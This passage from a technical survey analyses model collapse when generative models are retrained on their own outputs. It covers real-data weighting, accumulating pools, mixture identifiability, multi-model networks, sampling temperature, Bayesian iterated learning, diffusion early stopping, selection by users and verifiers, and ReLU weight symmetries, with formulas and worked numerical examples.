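Weighting makes little difference when half the data is real, but when only 1 percent is real, it cuts the error to about a fifth of what pooling gives. He and colleagues obtain the same optimal weight for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and even for a method with no parameters that resamples the observed values. If the developer knows the number of rounds in advance and can generate enough synthetic data, a weight chosen for that number of rounds reduces the error further. The error then falls almost as fast as it would if all past real data were still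 available.

The variance of a Gaussian is an exception. With m synthetic samples per round, the expected squared error of the estimate becomes infinite if w is below about 1/m, even though real data arrive in every round. As in the loop without real data, rare runs with a very large variance dominate the average.

### Adding fresh data to a growing pool

Weighting requires knowing which samples are real. Turgeman and Tirer analyse a developer who cannot tell, keeps everything, and treats all samples alike. Let bₜ be the size of the batch added in round t, rₜ its expected real share, and Nₜ the size of the pool including that batch. For Gaussian data, the estimated mean and covariance converge to the true ones exactly when

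r₁b₁/N₁ + r₂b₂/N₂ + r₃b₃/N₃ + … = ∞.

Each term, rₜbₜ/Nₜ, is the share of the pool that is both new and real. Adding the batch multiplies the expected error of the mean, given the current estimate, by 1 − rₜbₜ/Nₜ, so the term is also the fraction of the current error that the round removes on average. The product of the factors 1 − rₜbₜ/Nₜ goes to zero exactly when the terms add up to infinity.

With equal batches, bₜ/Nₜ is about 1/t. Any constant r above zero is then enough, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. A real share that falls as 1/log t is also enough, but one that falls as 1/√t is not. In that last case the number of real samples still grows without limit, reaching about 20,000 after a million rounds with batches of ten. Someone who could recognise the real samples could estimate P* as accurately as desired by waiting long enough, but a fit that treats all samples alike does not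 converge to P*.

Keeping old data can even prevent convergence, because it slows the correction as well as the drift. In the earlier example, the real share falls as 1/t and the batches grow as t². A developer who discards old batches recovers P* in the limit. If the developer keeps them, the newest batch makes up about 3/t of the pool, so the terms of the sum are about 3/t² and their total is finite. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's simulations with 50 categories, accumulation likewise did not lead to consistency when batches grew as t² or t³.

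For a constant real share and equal batches, Turgeman and Tirer also determine how fast the expected squared error of the mean falls as the pool size N grows:

| Real share of each batch | Expected squared error is proportional to |
|---|---|
| r > 1/2 | 1/N |
| r = 1/2 | (log N)/N |
| r < 1/2 | 1/N²ʳ |

Multiplying an error by 1 − r/t in each round t shrinks it roughly as t⁻ʳ, so its square shrinks roughly as t⁻²ʳ. Sampling noise alone would give a squared error of order 1/t. The change comes at r = 1/2 because below that value the squares of old errors shrink more slowly than 1/t and dominate the total.

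At r = 0.1, halving the squared error takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data. At r = 0.01, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much, so convergence holds mathematically but is too slow to be useful. The error may also rise before it falls. At r = 0.1, it first rises by 25 percent when training starts with 20 real samples and adds batches of ten.

Recognising the real samples is worth a great deal in this situation. When the pool reaches a million samples at r = 0.1, about 100,000 of them are real, but the estimate is only about as accurate as one from a hundred real samples. If more than half of each batch is real, perfect detection improves accuracy by no more than a constant factor, however large the pool. (A diffusion model that Turgeman and Tirer trained on small photographs followed broadly the same pattern.)

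### Reading P* off a mixed corpus

Even a huge mixed corpus, together with the model that wrote its synthetic part, does not determine P* if the data are unlabeled and the real fraction r is unknown. Suppose the model is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2, and 24 percent of the tosses in the corpus are heads. If r = 0.4, the real coin has θ* = 0.3, but if r = 0.1, it has θ* = 0.6. Every r from 0.05 to 1 is compatible with the corpus for some θ*, and more tosses from the same mixture would not narrow this range.

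*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that, in general, one can assign part of the known component to the unknown one and obtain another valid decomposition. *Identifiability of two-component skew normal mixtures with one known component* (2018) proves that identifying the share is equivalent to identifying the unknown component. If the share of real data, r, is known, one can subtract the synthetic part and recover P* as [Q − (1 − r)P_θ]/r.

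The corpus does set an upper limit on the synthetic share. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) credits Blanchard and colleagues with the result that this limit is the smallest value of q(x)/p_θ(x), where q is the density of the mixture. For the coin, the ratio is 0.24/0.2 = 1.2 for heads and 0.76/0.8 = 0.95 for tails, so at most 95 percent of the tosses are synthetic. The true share equals this maximum if P* is "irreducible", meaning that P* is not a mixture with P_θ as one component. The 0.3 coin is not irreducible, because it is equivalent to a mixture of the 0.2 coin and a coin that always lands heads.

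*Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that two Gaussians with different means pass the test if the known one is at least as wide as the unknown one. But the evidence lies far out in the tails. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 0.1, the density of P* does not fall to half the model's density until about seven standard deviations from the centre, where almost no data appear.

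Assumptions about the shape of P* help more. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) shows that if the unknown component is a shifted copy of the known one, the mixture determines both the share r and the shift d. For Gaussians with variance 1, mixing moves the mean by rd and raises the variance by r(1 − r)d², which gives two equations for two unknowns. A better model has a smaller d, which makes it harder to determine how much of the corpus the model wrote. With r and d both 0.1, the variance rises by only 0.0009, and reducing its sampling error to that size takes about 2.5 million samples.

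The same limit applies to detectors. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that the share of real samples a classifier rejects plus the share of synthetic samples it accepts is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between P* and the model. If that distance is 0.05 and the classifier rejects 10 percent of the real samples, it must accept at least 85 percent of the synthetic ones. If 10 percent of the data was real before filtering, at most about 10.5 percent is real afterward.

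If r is known, they suggest correcting each new estimate by

θₜ + (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)/r.

In the coin example with r = 0.4, this gives 0.2 + 0.04/0.4 = 0.3 at once. With limited data, dividing by r also magnifies the noise. For a Gaussian mean at r = 0.1, the corrected estimate has a squared error of 100/n, compared with 5.3/n for the uncorrected loop in the long run. The correction is useful mainly when n is very large and the current model is still far from P*.

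Running the loop requires none of this information. In the coin example, the next estimate is 0.24 whether r is 0.4 and θ* is 0.3, or r is 0.1 and θ* is 0.6. The estimates then diverge. In the first case, the next one is 0.264 and later ones approach 0.3, while in the second, the next one is 0.276 and later ones approach 0.6. A single mixed corpus therefore leaves θ* undetermined, but a developer can recover it just by refitting on a sequence of mixed corpora, each with new real tosses.

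### A synthetic source that never improves

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) find in *Strong Model Collapse* that even if only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can eventually stop improving the model. This seems incompatible with the results above.

Their theory concerns a single linear regression, with no repeated training. The real labels follow one vector of coefficients, and the synthetic labels follow that vector plus a random vector δ. With many more samples than coefficients, and inputs of variance 1, the excess error approaches (1 − r)² times the average squared length of δ. This limit doesn't depend on the number of samples, so bringing the error to zero requires removing almost all of the synthetic data or giving it almost no weight.

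With unlimited data, the fitted coefficients are off by (1 − r)δ, the same error that remains after one round of the loop starting from an error of δ. In the loop, each newly fitted model becomes the next synthetic source, so the error shrinks to (1 − r)δ, then (1 − r)²δ, and so on. In the regression of Dohmatob and colleagues, the source's error stays at δ. At r = 0.1, the remaining squared error is 81 percent of the original after one fit and about 1.5 percent after twenty rounds of the loop.

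Conclusions about weighting differ because the synthetic sources differ. For He and colleagues, the source is the previous model, which becomes more accurate as n grows, so its samples should get a positive weight. A source with a permanent error should get less weight as the amount of real data increases.

"Strong" refers to how little synthetic data it takes to create a permanent error, not the size of that error. With 1 percent synthetic data, the excess error is one ten-thousandth of the squared mismatch. Whether that matters depends on how small the model's other errors are. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that a poor synthetic source usually harms larger models more, although this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training samples.

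Real training data may contain both types of source: new output from the latest model, and old web pages that a discontinued model wrote. Let a share s come from a source with a fixed error δ, a share r from P*, and the rest from the current model. With unlimited data, the error in the next round is (1 − r − s) times the current error plus sδ, so it settles at

sδ/(r + s).

With r = 0.1 and s = 0.01, this is about 9 percent of δ. If all the other data were real, a single fit would be off by only 1 percent of δ. The loop therefore amplifies a small permanent contamination, because each model's error carries over into the data used to train the next.

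### Models that train on one another

Models that learn from each other can contaminate one another in a similar way. Wu and colleagues draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. Sources that never update, whether real data or a frozen model, count as stable. If no path of arrows leads from a stable source to a group of models, the group drifts like a single model under replacement. Wu and colleagues prove that every model in such a group collapses, and so does every model that can be reached by a path from the group, even if most of its own data are real.

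In one example, three models train only on one another, and a fourth trains on real data combined with the output of one of the three. All four collapse. In another example, adding a single arrow turns a frozen model into one that updates, and every model in the network collapses, including one that receives real data in each round.

Wu and colleagues define collapse by relative error, which grows without bound in these models, though possibly very slowly. For a Gaussian mean with n samples per round, the error of an isolated model is T/n after T rounds. A model that takes 1 percent of its data from the isolated model and the rest from P* inherits one ten-thousandth of that error. The inherited part therefore takes 10,000 rounds to equal the error of one fit to n real samples.

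If every model has some real data of its own, no group is isolated. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues from one model to many for this case. It uses a matrix whose entry for models i and j is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j, multiplied by a factor that measures how strongly model i passes on errors. An equilibrium is locally stable if all eigenvalues of this matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. For identical one-parameter models whose family contains P*, the factor is 1 − r, so any positive share r of real data is enough for local stability.

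Training can be stable without each model recovering its own data distribution. P* remains an equilibrium if all models learn from it and can represent it, but models with different real data generally settle away from their own distributions. Suppose one developer's coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and another's with probability 0.7, and each developer takes 10 percent of its data from its own coin and 90 percent from the other's model. With unlimited data, the two models' probabilities of heads settle at about 0.489 and 0.511.

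Wei and colleagues give a general bound on this loss of diversity. When the arrows run equally in both directions and each model can represent its training mixture, the variance between the models is at most the variance between their real data divided by (1 + λμ)², where λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data and μ measures how tightly the network is connected. For the two coins, λ is 9 and μ is 2, so the gap of 0.4 between the real coins shrinks by a factor of 19, to 0.021.

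## Wrong model families, biased fitting and altered sampling

Most of the results so far assume that the model family contains P* and that each round copies the current model without systematic error. Real models violate both assumptions. Over repeated rounds, systematic copying errors usually do far more damage than a model family that doesn't contain P*.

When the family does not contain P*, maximum likelihood with unlimited data gives the pseudo-true parameter θ†, whose distribution has the smallest divergence from P*. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit in this case, and that it may be correct for particular quantities.

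Suppose P* is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −2 and 2. The closest single Gaussian has the same mean and variance as P*, 0 and 5, but its density at 0, between the peaks, is more than three times that of P*.

Identifiability doesn't guarantee that there is only one pseudo-true parameter. A family containing only two Gaussians, with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, is identifiable. But both are equally close to a P* centred at 0, so which one the first fit selects depends on sampling noise.

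Under replacement with unlimited data, a wrong model family reduces accuracy only in the first fit. For example, a single Gaussian can't reproduce the two peaks of a mixture, so the first fit loses them, and every later fit returns the same Gaussian.

Adding a share r of real data to each round doesn't bring the peaks back, because θ† is the best fit both to the real data and to the model's own output. A later developer who switches to a richer family can recover the peaks from the real data, but not from the single Gaussian's outputs.

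Real data still pull the loop back to θ† after a disturbance. A Gaussian fit matches the mean and the average square of its training data, so each round multiplies the error in both by 1 − r, as it would if the family contained P*. For general families, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the earlier stability condition of Bertrand's group, which required more than two thirds of the data to be real. The new condition is λ < α/(2Lε), provided Lε < α, where λ is again the ratio of synthetic to real data and ε is the distance between P* and the best model. If Lε is a tenth of α, the theorem allows fewer than five synthetic samples for every real one. As ε goes to zero, it allows any ratio.

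All this assumes that every round uses the same family. If developers alternate between Gaussians and Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the variance grows even though both families are identifiable and every fit is exact, with unlimited data. A Gaussian fit matches the average squared distance from the centre, whereas a Laplace fit matches the average absolute distance, so each cycle from Gaussian to Laplace and back multiplies the variance by 4/π, or about 1.27. After ten cycles the variance is about 11 times too large. A loop that passes through several developers' models can therefore drift even if none of those models would cause the drift alone.

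### Rounds with a systematic bias

With unlimited data, each round applies a fixed rule that turns the current model into the next one. Exact maximum likelihood and faithful sampling give a neutral rule, which leaves every member of the family unchanged. Most other rules leave only a few distributions unchanged, and the loop moves towards whichever of these attract it. P* then matters only as a starting point. For example, the coin-fitter that always returns 99 percent of the true probability of heads has a single fixed point, the coin that never lands heads.

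Kernel density estimation shows how a common method can have this effect. It places a small Gaussian bump with standard deviation h, called the bandwidth, on each data point and averages the bumps. To sample from the result, one picks a data point at random and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation h. Every round therefore adds h² to the variance, and after t rounds a sample has the variance

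σ² + th²,

where σ² is the variance of P*. At h = 0.5, the two peaks at −2 and 2 merge into one after twelve rounds.

*A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (2024) describes a loop of this kind with 300 rounds and finds the same collapse at bandwidths of 0.5 and 0.1. The note relates the collapse to the sampling error of a refitted Gaussian. But over 300 rounds, smoothing alone adds 75 to the variance at a bandwidth of 0.5 and 3 at a bandwidth of 0.1, however many samples each round uses.

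With n samples per round, sampling noise works against the smoothing by shrinking the variance of each model by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. The two effects balance at an expected variance of nh². With n = 100 and h = 0.5, this is 25, whether the variance of P* was 1 or 1,000. (The centre of the distribution keeps wandering from round to round, which accounts for the rest of the th².)

Using a smaller bandwidth for larger samples makes the method consistent in n on real data, but the bias still accumulates when the fit is repeated on its own outputs. A standard rule of thumb sets h to 1.06 times the standard deviation, divided by the fifth root of n. With 10,000 samples, h² is 2.8 percent of the variance. That matters little in a single fit, but over repeated rounds the variance doubles about every 25 rounds and grows sixteenfold in a hundred. The bias shrinks only as n^(−2/5), so by the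 earlier rule for biased estimators, the batches must grow faster than t^2.5 to keep the total drift finite.

### Temperature

Developers often alter the sampling step on purpose. Most language models have a temperature setting, τ. A model that assigns probability pᵢ to option i produces it with a probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/τ). Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the options that are already likely, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

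With two options, the effect is to divide the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by τ. A temperature of 0.8 multiplies them by 1.25. If the original distribution is 60/40, the log-odds start at about 0.41 and reach 3.78 after ten rounds of replacement with unlimited data, which corresponds to a split of about 98/2. The share of the first option develops as follows:

| Rounds of sampling and refitting | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.25 |
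|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 60% | 58.0% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 60% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 60% | 51.1% |

At a temperature of 0.8, an even split is also a fixed point, but it is unstable, so any lead for either option grows until that option has probability 1. At 1.25, every starting probability except 0 and 1 converges to the even split.

Fresh real data limit the drift but no longer return the model to P*. If 10 percent of each round's data come from the 60/40 distribution and the rest from the model at temperature 0.8, the loop settles at about 92/8. If half the data are real, it settles at about 63/37. In a neutral loop, either share of real data would return the model to 60/40.

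Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, prove long-run results for a training set that keeps all earlier data and grows by a limited number of samples per round. They assume a finite set of possible outputs and a model flexible enough to match the frequencies in its training data closely. At sampling temperatures above 1, some outputs may nearly disappear, and the others approach equal probabilities. Below 1, probability concentrates on a few outputs, and if the model matches the frequencies exactly, almost every starting point leads to a single output. Adding a small amount of real data in each round changes these results only slightly.

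At a temperature of exactly 1, the probabilities drift only a limited distance, provided that the model's fitting errors average to zero. Marchi and colleagues compare this case to a marginally stable system in control theory. Similarly, a ball on a level table stays where someone puts it but rolls if the table tilts even slightly.

Accumulation makes the drift very slow. When the pool contains N samples, a new one can move the frequencies by only about 1/N, so the drift depends on the logarithm of the pool's size. In the 60/40 example at temperature 0.8, reaching 98/2 takes ten rounds under replacement, but under accumulation the pool has to grow to roughly 30,000 times its original size. A developer may therefore never see the theorem's final state, although the drift towards it starts in the first round.

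### Learners with a prior

Language evolution researchers analysed such loops long before others studied them in generative models. People learn a language from others who learned it the same way, a process called iterated learning. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed the case where every learner follows Bayes' rule.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h, which here is a language. After receiving data d, the learner computes the posterior probability P(h | d), which is proportional to P(d | h)P(h). The learner then samples one language from this posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

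If the first learner's language h is drawn from the prior, h and the data d have the joint distribution P(h)P(d | h). The next learner replaces h with a new draw from P(h | d), which leaves that joint distribution unchanged, so the second language and every later one also follow the prior. Alternating between drawing h given d and d given h is Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical algorithm. The chain therefore converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as every language can eventually lead to every other.

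Suppose this rule is applied to the coin, with a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1. If the current coin has parameter θ and each round has n tosses, the next learner's estimate averages (nθ + 1)/(n + 2). With ten tosses per round, the average moves from 0.3 to 0.333 in one round and halves its distance from 0.5 about every four rounds. With a thousand tosses, halving takes about 350 rounds. Unlike under maximum likelihood, the chain never gets stuck at 0 or 1. In the long run all values of θ are equally likely, however many tosses each round has, though more tosses slow the loss of θ*.

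Griffiths and Kalish also work through a case with two languages, in which each learner hears whether a certain word applies to a single object. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make errors 5 percent of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 0.6. The influence of the original language then shrinks to about 40 percent of its previous size with each learner. After five learners, about 60 percent of chains are at the first language, and the starting language changes that share by only about one percentage point.

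The exception is when the two languages disagree about every object and speakers never make errors. One word then identifies the speaker's language, and each language lasts forever. For a language to last forever with such learners, each finite batch of data must completely rule out the alternatives. Plain identifiability is a weaker condition, requiring only that the two languages give different distributions, which is also true in the previous example.

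### Learners who maximise

Many learners, including most machine-learning systems, choose the single best hypothesis instead of sampling from the posterior. In the two-language case, if every learner picks the language with the highest posterior probability, the first language ends up with about 95 percent of chains. Its prior is 0.6, but any prior between 0.5 and 0.95 would lead to the same share, because the prior only breaks ties when the data fit both languages equally well. Griffiths and Kalish identify this version with the stochastic expectation-maximisation algorithm and conclude that such chains tend to stay around the languages with the highest prior probability.

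Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, derive a more precise result for exponential families. With large batches and learners that maximise the posterior, the long-run density of the parameter is proportional to the square of the prior density, provided that square has a finite integral. For a Gaussian mean with a Gaussian prior, this distribution has the same centre as the prior and half its variance. By contrast, maximum likelihood estimates wander without limit, and sampling from the posterior reproduces the prior.

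In ordinary statistics, the prior stops mattering as the sample size n grows. In the loop, the prior's effect per round also shrinks as 1/n, but sampling noise accumulates at the same rate, so the final balance between the two doesn't depend on n. This matters beyond Bayesian statistics because developers of neural networks often penalise large weights during training, and a common form of this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred at zero.

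A prior doesn't always prevent collapse. Jangjoo and colleagues give the example of Poisson distributions, which describe counts, with an exponential prior on the mean. The loop still ends with a model that produces only zeros. Adding one new real data point from a Poisson distribution each round is enough to prevent this.

"Preventing collapse" can still leave a large error. For maximum-likelihood estimation of the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, with one real sample per round, the paper's formula gives a long-run squared error of one half. The typical error is therefore about 0.7, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the data, and enlarging the synthetic batch doesn't reduce it.

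### Limits for richer models

These examples have one or two parameters. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves a result for almost any type of data, including continuous curves. Each sample comes from P* with probability r and otherwise from the current model, and the fit reproduces the training sample's distribution exactly. If r = 0, every run ends at a single random outcome, as the coin and the vocabulary did. For any r above zero, the models keep fluctuating, but their long-run average is P*.

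Borkar calls the second case "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse. Each model is noisier than P*, and successive models resemble one another, but their average is P* because the fit is unbiased. The expected distribution in the next round is r P* + (1 − r) times the current one, so only P* stays the same in expectation. If the fit or the sampling is biased, a different distribution stays the same instead.

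Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, have such a bias. They learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data, and they make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, at a small time t₀, which leaves a trace of noise in the output. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) determine the effect of this noise over many rounds of training, assuming unlimited data and no other errors.

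Early stopping turns each data point x from the training distribution into

e^(−t₀/2) x + √(1 − e^(−t₀)) z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. Write U_s for the effect of this noise over a total time s. A sample that passes through two rounds goes through the process twice, for a total time of 2t₀, and so on. With a real share of r in each round, the loop converges to

r U_t₀(P*) + r(1 − r) U_2t₀(P*) + r(1 − r)² U_3t₀(P*) + …

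This limit is a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of P*. The most recent real data have been blurred once, and older data have been blurred several times. The loop converges to the limit at a geometric rate. As r goes to zero, the limit becomes a standard Gaussian, which contains no information about P*.

Suppose P* has two equal peaks at −0.9 and 0.9, each with variance 0.19, and t₀ = 0.01. A copy of P* keeps both peaks through 48 rounds of blurring, and they merge in the next. Copies that still have two peaks make up more than 99 percent of the limiting mixture if 10 percent of each round's data are real, but only about 38 percent if 1 percent are real.

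Khelifa and colleagues also show which features suffer most. They describe a distribution by a series of coefficients, in which low degrees capture properties such as the mean and variance, and high degrees capture finer structure, including details of the tails. The loop multiplies each coefficient of degree k by

r e^(−kt₀/2) / [1 − (1 − r) e^(−kt₀/2)].

At t₀ = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the mean keeps 95 percent of its original value, but a coefficient of degree ten keeps only 66 percent. With r = 0.01, the degree-ten coefficient keeps only 16 percent. None of the factors is zero, so the limiting distribution still identifies P* for someone who knows r, t₀ and the limit exactly, since they could divide the limit's coefficients by the factors to reconstruct P*. However, a developer who samples from the limiting distribution without this correction gets the wrong distribution.

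One remedy is to shrink the stopping time t₀ towards zero over the rounds. The error-free loop then converges to P* for any fixed positive r. In practice, a smaller t₀ makes the last steps harder to estimate, which limits how fast a developer can reduce it.

Real diffusion models also make errors in learning and in computing the steps. If these errors move the output by at most δ in each round, the models end up within δ/(1 − κ) of the ideal limit, where κ = √(1 − r) e^(−t₀/2). At r = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.01, this bound is about 18δ. When Khelifa and colleagues retrained a model for eight rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its images gradually lost fine detail. Early stopping leaves noise that adds fine-grained variation to an image, so it cannot explain the loss. The team attributes the loss to smoothing by the trained network, a second bias that accumulates over the rounds.

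### Selection by people

People rarely publish everything a model produces. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The JourneyDB dataset consists of these enlarged pictures. Ferbach and colleagues model this choice by giving each output x a reward u(x) and assuming that a user picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^{u(x)}.

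With many candidates per choice, selection multiplies the probability of each output by e^u(x) and rescales the total to 1. If the next model reproduces the selected data exactly, the distribution after t rounds is proportional to

p₀(x) e^(t u(x)),

where p₀ is the first model. Two equally common kinds of picture whose rewards differ by 0.2 reach a ratio of 88 to 12 after ten rounds. Low temperature strengthens whatever is already common, but selection can also promote something rare. A kind of picture that starts at 1 percent and has a reward advantage of 1 becomes the majority in the fifth round.

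The average of e^u(x) rises in every round until all remaining outputs have the maximum reward. Those outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another. This is an improvement for a developer who wants outputs that people like. Reinforcement learning from human feedback deliberately trains a model for high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in the limit of many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same result as this method with a penalty weight of 1/t. Each further round therefore automatically weakens the equivalent penalty.

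The same process is undesirable for a developer who wants to preserve P*. Even if real data enter every round, P* is no longer a fixed point unless all its outputs have the same reward. However, Ferbach and colleagues prove that enough real data keep the model within a bounded divergence of P*. Their guarantee requires more than three quarters of the data to be real when users choose among four pictures, and more than half when they choose between two.

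They tested selection on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are divided equally among ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing only aeroplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The shares of the classes became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

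Preferences may also change as people get used to what models show them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove that a loop of this kind, trained only on selected outputs, has several possible end states, each with a single output. Which one it reaches depends on which output has an early advantage. With a large enough share of reference data, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point.

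### Selection by verifiers

In some tasks, an independent check can tell whether an output is correct. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a single round in which a model labels examples, a verifier discards some of them, and a new model trains on the rest. Let p be the share of wrong labels, and suppose that the verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels are in the majority after verification if (1 − p)φ > pψ, or equivalently if

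p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

For the linear classifiers in the theory, a new model trained on unlimited data reaches the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below this threshold, and gets every answer wrong if the share is above it. The threshold is one half without a verifier. A verifier that keeps all correct labels and half of the wrong ones raises it to two thirds, so even an imperfect verifier can help.

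Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task with exactly one right answer. Its first answer was within 1 percent of the truth in 20 percent of cases. In 60 percent of cases, at least one of its 50 best candidates was that accurate, but the model's own probabilities didn't help identify it. A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original, while a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. This improvement is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because each of the verifier's verdicts adds information about the truth that the model's outputs alone don't contain.

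A more capable model is not always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news articles and then selected some of its summaries for further training. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select summaries was about as useful as selecting them at random. Selection by the original Llama-2 model gave better results. The researchers suggest that this model tended to select summaries that were easy to learn from, and note that the larger pool of articles also added new information.

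Whether verification discards anything the developer wants depends on the task. If a question has one right answer, the developer loses nothing by discarding the others. But if P* is the way people actually write, including their mistakes and unusual phrasing, repeatedly training on only approved text moves the model away from P*.

Repeated filtering compounds the effects of a verifier's good and bad criteria alike. Suppose each new model reproduces the verified data exactly. A verifier that is half as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one halves the odds of error in every round, so an error rate of 40 percent falls below 0.1 percent after ten rounds. But if the same verifier is also 10 percent more likely to keep a long answer than an equally good short one, the odds of a long answer rise by 10 percent per round. If half the answers are long at the start, more than 99 percent are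 long after fifty rounds.

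## Where neural networks break the identifiability conditions

In the family with mean a + b, non-identifiability affects only the parameters, and repeated refitting preserves the distribution. In linear regression with too few examples to determine the weights, non-identifiability can cause repeated refitting to erase everything learned from the original data, even when the labels have no noise.

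Suppose each input is a list of d numbers and its label is their weighted sum, with true coefficients β*. If a round has n < d examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit all the examples exactly. A common choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent, which improves a fit in small steps, converges to this fit if all coefficients start at zero.

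For example, let the true coefficients be (3, 4), and suppose each round trains on one example. The first input is (1, 0), so its label is 3. Every coefficient vector (3, b) fits, and the minimum-norm choice is (3, 0). If the next input is (0, 1), this model labels it 0, and the minimum-norm fit to that example is (0, 0). After two rounds, the loop has lost both coefficients, although the same two inputs with real labels would have determined both.

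In general, each fit keeps the part of the coefficient vector that lies in the n directions spanned by the inputs and sets the rest to zero. If the inputs are new in every round and point equally often in all directions, a fit keeps n/d of the squared length on average. After T fits,

E‖β‖² = (n/d)ᵀ ‖β*‖².

With 90 examples for every 100 coefficients, about 35 percent of ‖β*‖² is left after ten fits, and the expected squared error is the other 65 percent. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, prove the large-dimensional version of this result and show that the coefficients go to zero whenever infinitely many rounds have too few examples. If every round reuses the same inputs, the first fit removes the directions that the inputs don't cover, and later fits remove nothing more.

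With at least d independent inputs, each noise-free fit is exact and the loop keeps β* forever. The full distribution of inputs and labels therefore identifies β*, but the n inputs of a single round don't. Redner's quotient cannot help here because it would merge vectors that give the same labels on this round's inputs but different labels on the next round's.

The damage also depends on how the developer chooses among the coefficient vectors that fit the labels. If gradient descent starts from the previous round's coefficients instead of zero, the coefficients never change, because they already fit the noise-free labels they generated.

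Real labels limit the forgetting. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, study a loop in which every input gets both a real and a synthetic label, and the fit uses their average with weight w on the real one. With new inputs in each round and no noise, their formula for the limiting squared error is

(1 − n/d) ‖β*‖² / [1 − (n/d)(1 − w)²].

At n/d = 0.9, this is 37 percent of ‖β*‖² for w = 0.1 and 13 percent for w = 0.5, compared with 10 percent for a single fit to real labels. When the labels are noisy and the inputs stay the same, the best weight is about 0.618, the golden-ratio value He and colleagues found for models with few parameters.

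Pooling can be much worse than averaging. Suppose that n inputs have only real labels, n others have only synthetic labels, and the model has more than 2n coefficients. Garg and colleagues prove that the error grows without limit if

(d/n − 1) / [(d/n)(d/n − 2)] > 1,

which holds when d is between 2n and about 2.62n. With 100 real examples, 100 synthetic ones and 250 coefficients, each round multiplies the inherited squared error by about 1.2, even though half the data are real. The fit has to match correct labels on some inputs and wrong labels on others with few coefficients to spare, and small disagreements then require large coefficients. A developer who discarded the synthetic examples would have a constant error of 60 percent of ‖β*‖², apart from noise. The earlier result that any positive share of real data pulls a nearby model towards θ* assumed unlimited data and an invertible Fisher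 matrix. Here the data matrix has neither enough rows nor an inverse.

### Different weights, same function

Neural networks have further ambiguities that no amount of data can remove. Because the order of the hidden units doesn't matter, a layer with ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent versions. These versions are usually isolated from one another, like the two labelings of the halibut mixture, and don't by themselves make the Fisher matrix singular.

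Networks with the widely used ReLU unit break the identifiability conditions because their weights can be rescaled without changing the output. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the network's output. For a positive input x, a unit with incoming weight v = 2 and outgoing weight u = 3 contributes uvx = 6x, as does one with v = 4 and u = 1.5. The equivalent weights form a curve. If outputs have Gaussian noise with variance 1 and the inputs are positive with an average square of 1, the Fisher matrix for (v, u) at (2, 3) has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), so its determinant is 36 − 36 = 0.

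*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is singular at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite a proof that, for some ReLU architectures, reordering and rescaling are the only changes of the weights that preserve the function. They also cite a stronger negative result, that two networks can compute almost the same function even when no choice of equivalent weights brings them close together.

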